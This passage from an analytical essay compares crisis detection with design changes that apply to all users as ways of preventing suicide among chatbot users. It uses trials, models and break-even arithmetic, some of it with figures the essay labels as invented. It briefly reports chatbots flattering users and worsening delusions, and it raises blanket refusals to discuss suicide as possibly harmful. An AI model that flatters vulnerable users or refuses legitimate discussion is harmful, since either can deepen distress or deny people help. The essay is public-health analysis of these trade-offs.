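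Hospitals have a similar problem. Turner and colleagues report that clinicians had usually rated the risk as low when they assessed people who later died by suicide. Some of those patients may really have been at low risk, as Rose's argument would suggest. But Turner and colleagues also point out that people hide their intentions, that intent can return quickly after an assessment, and that busy services are under pressure to rate patients as low-risk before discharging them. Better assessment might have caught some of these cases.

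For milder harms, the premise is true almost by definition. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who lose sleep, use a chatbot compulsively or withdraw from other people, although nothing in the conversation is overtly unsafe. Crisis detectors aren't designed to flag any of this. But these harms may be concentrated in a small group. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) notes that in two studies by OpenAI and MIT, the most isolated participants accounted for the link between heavy use and loneliness or dependence. A company might be able to identify these people from how long they use the chatbot, without reading their messages.

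### What a change does for the people it reaches

A new model reaches every user as soon as the company releases it, but it may make no difference to most of them. For example, making ChatGPT less flattering is unlikely to save the life of someone in danger who uses it only for spreadsheets.

The average effect is therefore the share of cases in which the change affects a relevant conversation, multiplied by how much it lowers the risk in those cases. Suppose only a fifth of the users who later die by suicide have such conversations (an invented figure). To cut suicides among all users by 1.2%, the change would have to lower the risk of that fifth by 6%. A 5.4% cut would require lowering their risk by 27%, which is a lot to expect from a change in tone.

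*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) argues that if the highest estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support are correct, even a marginal effect on each user could be profound for the population. This is a reason to measure small effects, but not evidence that any particular change has one. The trials of single design choices measured loneliness, attachment and mood, and mostly found little effect.

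A change could prevent enough suicide attempts to matter and still have an effect too small to measure. The staggered release described earlier, in which half of ChatGPT's users get the change four weeks before the other half, could reveal a difference in attempts of about 2%. A change that cut attempts by 1.2% might prevent as many as crisis detection does, yet show no clear effect in that trial. To measure it, the company would need roughly two months between the two releases and a way to learn about every attempt.

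### Harm the chatbot doesn't cause

Removing a chatbot's harmful features can prevent only the harm those features cause. If flattery contributes to 1% of users' suicides, removing it can prevent at most 1% of them. Detection doesn't have this limit, because a helpline or a friend might also help a flagged user who is in danger because of debt, grief or illness unrelated to the chatbot.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has roughly estimated that 1,500 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. According to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*, he started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and multiplied by ChatGPT users' share of the world's population. The estimate includes users' deaths whether or not ChatGPT played any part in them. Based on the break-even figures, ChatGPT's harmful features would have to cause about 18 of the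 1,500 deaths each week before removing them could match detection at an *S* of 13%, and about 81 at an *S* of 60%.

Both numbers are possible, and the effect on an individual could be tiny. If something about the chatbot raised every user's risk by 1.2%, it would account for about 1.2% of their suicides. But most suicides must have other causes, since about 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023 (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*), when far fewer people used chatbots than do now.

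Psychiatric records from Denmark provide one of the few counts of people whom chatbots may have harmed. The study covered 54,000 patients, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). Researchers searched the clinical notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found them in the notes of 126 patients. They judged that 38 of these patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences, most commonly worse delusions (11 patients), PsyPost reports. Those 38 patients were about one in 1,400 of everyone in the study.

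The true number could be much higher, because staff record chatbot use only when they learn of it. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such entries became more common over time. But the notes can't establish that a chatbot made someone worse, since people may also use chatbots more as their condition deteriorates.

Other evidence doesn't measure the chatbot's share any better. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles, many of them conceptual papers, tests on invented cases or studies of correlations. Lawsuits describe how harm might happen, but their number is a poor guide to how often it does. Tech Justice Law announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Until someone measures the chatbot's share, nobody can tell whether removing harmful features could prevent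 as many suicides as detection.

### Whether a helpful chatbot escapes the limit

A chatbot that actively helps people could lower risk that comes from elsewhere in their lives. For example, it may prevent a suicide by talking someone through a night of panic after they are made redundant. At most, such a chatbot could prevent all suicides among the people who confide in it, including those to which it would not have contributed.

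This is possible in principle. Saltz and Leibowicz think chatbots could play a key part in people's overall well-being, and the breakup trial found that one session with a purpose-built chatbot reduced distress. But no trial described here has shown that a chatbot reduces suicide attempts. Giving everyone an active helper also adds something new, which requires strong evidence of safety under Rose's rule. The failure of mindfulness and coping lessons in schools is another reason for caution.

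If chatbots already help some people, design changes meant to protect users could take that help away. According to NPR, a 2026 study found that as many as one in five American teenagers and young adults use digital tools such as chatbots for their mental health. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot's warmth contributes to 2% of suicides among its users but also prevents a number equal to 1.5% of them. Removing all of that warmth would prevent a net 0.5%, a quarter of the 2% the company might expect if it looked only at the harm.

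Refusing to discuss suicide at all could be worse. Altman suggested that ChatGPT might refuse even when users say they are writing a story or doing medical research, so that people in a fragile state can't use those reasons as a pretext. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that abruptly ending conversations can backfire, and that Question, Persuade, Refer builds trust through open dialogue before it offers help. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that reducing flattery does more good than harm, but doubtful that broad refusals do.

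### A trial in European schools

The closest direct comparison of the two strategies is the SEYLE trial, reported in *School-based suicide prevention programmes* (Wasserman et al., 2015). The trial randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European countries, with 11,110 pupils, to one of four groups. In the first, all pupils took part in Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM), a programme of role-play and lectures. In the second, mental health professionals followed up pupils whose questionnaires suggested a problem. In the third, teachers and other staff received training in Question, Persuade, Refer. The fourth was a control group.

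The groups did not differ at three months. By 12 months, 14 pupils in the YAM schools (0.70%) had newly attempted suicide, compared with 34 in the control schools (1.51%). YAM also reduced severe suicidal thoughts. Neither screening nor gatekeeper training had a statistically significant effect on attempts.

YAM more than halved suicide attempts, a far larger reduction than a design change would need in any row of the break-even table. But the analysis left out pupils who had ever attempted suicide or had severe suicidal thoughts in the two weeks before the trial. Screening is most likely to find these pupils, and they have the most to gain from it, so excluding them put screening at a disadvantage. There were also too few attempts to rule out a moderate effect of screening. The trial supports YAM, but it doesn't establish that a programme for everyone beats screening.

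National Elf Service, a website that appraises health research, called SEYLE good evidence that a universal programme can have a significant effect, but said it was unclear whether others could replicate the result and whether YAM was the most cost-effective approach. An early trial of another school programme, Sources of Strength, found no significant effects when it compared pairs of schools, but a later trial in 22 schools found fewer self-reported suicide attempts over 18 months, according to *Addressing Suicide and Mental Health Through Universal Childhood Intervention*.

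YAM is a poor model for a change in a chatbot's tone because pupils spent several hours practising difficult situations with classmates they would see again the next day. The programme is closer to the active helper than to the removal of a harmful feature, and any chatbot version would need its own trial.

### Small reductions among the healthy

Yip, So and colleagues (2014), in *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics*, used a mathematical model of Hong Kong to compare the two strategies. Each year, healthy people in the model can become mentally ill, die by suicide or die of something else. Mentally ill people can recover or die in the same two ways. Newborns replace the dead, and the population of seven million settles into an equilibrium in which 96% are healthy and 3.4% are mentally ill. (A Markov chain is a model in which the chances of each change depend only on a person's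 present state.)

The suicide rate is 8.34 per 100,000 a year among the healthy and 250 among the mentally ill, which is 30 times as high. Yip and colleagues calculated that a programme that lowered the rate by 1 per 100,000 would prevent 67 suicides a year among the healthy and 2.3 among the mentally ill.

The difference arises almost entirely because there are many more healthy people, but it also depends on measuring both reductions in deaths per 100,000. A reduction of 1 per 100,000 removes 12% of a healthy person's risk but only 0.4% of a mentally ill person's. If a programme instead cut either group's risk by 10%, the same model implies that it would prevent about as many suicides among the healthy (about 56) as among the mentally ill (about 59), because each group accounts for roughly half of the suicides.

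Yip and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of helping the healthy holds in practice only if lowering their risk is at least as feasible as lowering that of the mentally ill. They did not model the cost of either. A chatbot company can change its model for everyone fairly cheaply, which favours the population strategy, but the change may not be effective.

### The same care whatever the risk rating

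The mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast took an approach between treating everyone and treating only the people at highest risk. From late 2016, it offered a standard course of care to every patient who had recently attempted suicide, had suicidal thoughts and an earlier attempt, or entered hospital at risk of suicide. Patients got the same basic care whatever their diagnosis, the method they had used or the staff's view of their risk. It included a safety plan, advice on keeping lethal means out of reach and a visit within 48 hours of leaving hospital.

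Besides the 35% fall in repeat attempts described earlier, Turner and colleagues report a 23% fall in suicides among the service's patients, though they treat this figure cautiously because there were few deaths. Neither result comes from a randomised trial.

The service put 7,445 patients on the pathway in a little over four years, and the average number on it at any time almost doubled. In busier periods, staff completed fewer safety plans, care plans and follow-up visits (correlations of −0.46 to −0.50). Safety plans and quick follow-up are among the parts with the best evidence. Turner and colleagues warn that shifting attention to the larger group at lower risk could also harm the care of people with severe mental illness.

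The chatbot equivalent would be to respond with the same care to anyone who sounds distressed, without first grading their risk as moderate or high. Chatbots do this grading badly, since *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that several families of models failed to distinguish intermediate levels of risk. Software can also follow every step in more conversations, whereas reviewers need more time to read more flags. But Gold Coast's patients had already come to a hospital, and staff still had to establish that they were suicidal. The pathway supports dropping risk grades, but it doesn't show that a service can do without detection.

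### Inequality and better prediction

In 2008 the public health researchers Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin argued that measures for everyone can widen health inequalities, because people with more money, education and support may gain more from them. A break reminder could likewise do the most for the people who need it least. Someone with friends nearby may close the app and go to see them, while someone with nobody to visit may dismiss the reminder and keep typing.

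Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that population strategies don't necessarily widen inequality. They distinguished measures that require people to change their own behaviour from those that change the conditions people live in. Advice to eat better mainly helps people who can afford to follow it, whereas adding a nutrient to flour helps everyone who eats bread. Their distinction suggests that making a model less flattering is unlikely to widen inequality, because users don't have to do anything. The change might narrow inequality if the most isolated users suffer most from current models. A company could still create inequality by giving the safer model only to subscribers.

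Tech Policy Press' *We need political philosophy for mental health chatbots* makes the related objection, based partly on John Rawls's theory of justice, that benefits to many users can't justify the worst outcomes for a few who had no say in the design. The break-even formula doesn't account for this because it counts every prevented death equally. If a company dropped detection because a design change saved slightly more lives, people who had openly asked for help would get less of it. The article calls for both age-sensitive design and crisis detection that hands over to a human.

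A cheap and safe design change for everyone would still be worth making if prediction improved, although it would have to meet a higher standard. *S* and sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so with uptake times effect at 10%, even a detector that found every user who would otherwise die by suicide would prevent only 10% of suicides. A design change could prevent some of the remaining 90%. A real detector would also miss people who write nothing relevant.

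### Where the two strategies compete

Rose thought that competition between the two strategies was usually unnecessary, and this is mostly true of chatbots. A company needs to know which strategy is better only if it has to choose between them. If detection prevents 1.2% of suicides and a design change prevents 1%, doing both prevents almost 2.2%, provided that neither weakens the other.

Detection and changes for everyone compete for the staff budget. Clinicians who spend their time reviewing flags can't spend it writing standards for better replies or testing a new model. Reviewing takes more staff as the number of flags grows, while designing better replies costs about the same for a million users as for a billion.

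Detection and changes for everyone can also conflict within a single conversation. When a false alarm triggers a scripted referral in place of the careful answer that the company trained its model to give, the user loses the benefit of that training. Showing a banner beside the answer avoids this.

The most serious conflict is that a colder chatbot, or one that refuses to discuss suicide, may lead people to stop confiding in it, leaving the detector less text to analyze. Suppose, again for illustration, that a design change prevents 1% of suicides but leads a fifth of the people whom the detector would have flagged to keep quiet. If uptake times effect is 10% and *S* is 13%, the lost detection would have prevented about 0.2% of suicides, so the change would still be worthwhile. If *S* is 60%, the lost detection would have prevented about 1.1%, slightly more than the change prevents. A company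 could look for this effect by releasing the change to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half write openly about suicide, although a lower number could also mean that fewer of them are suicidal.
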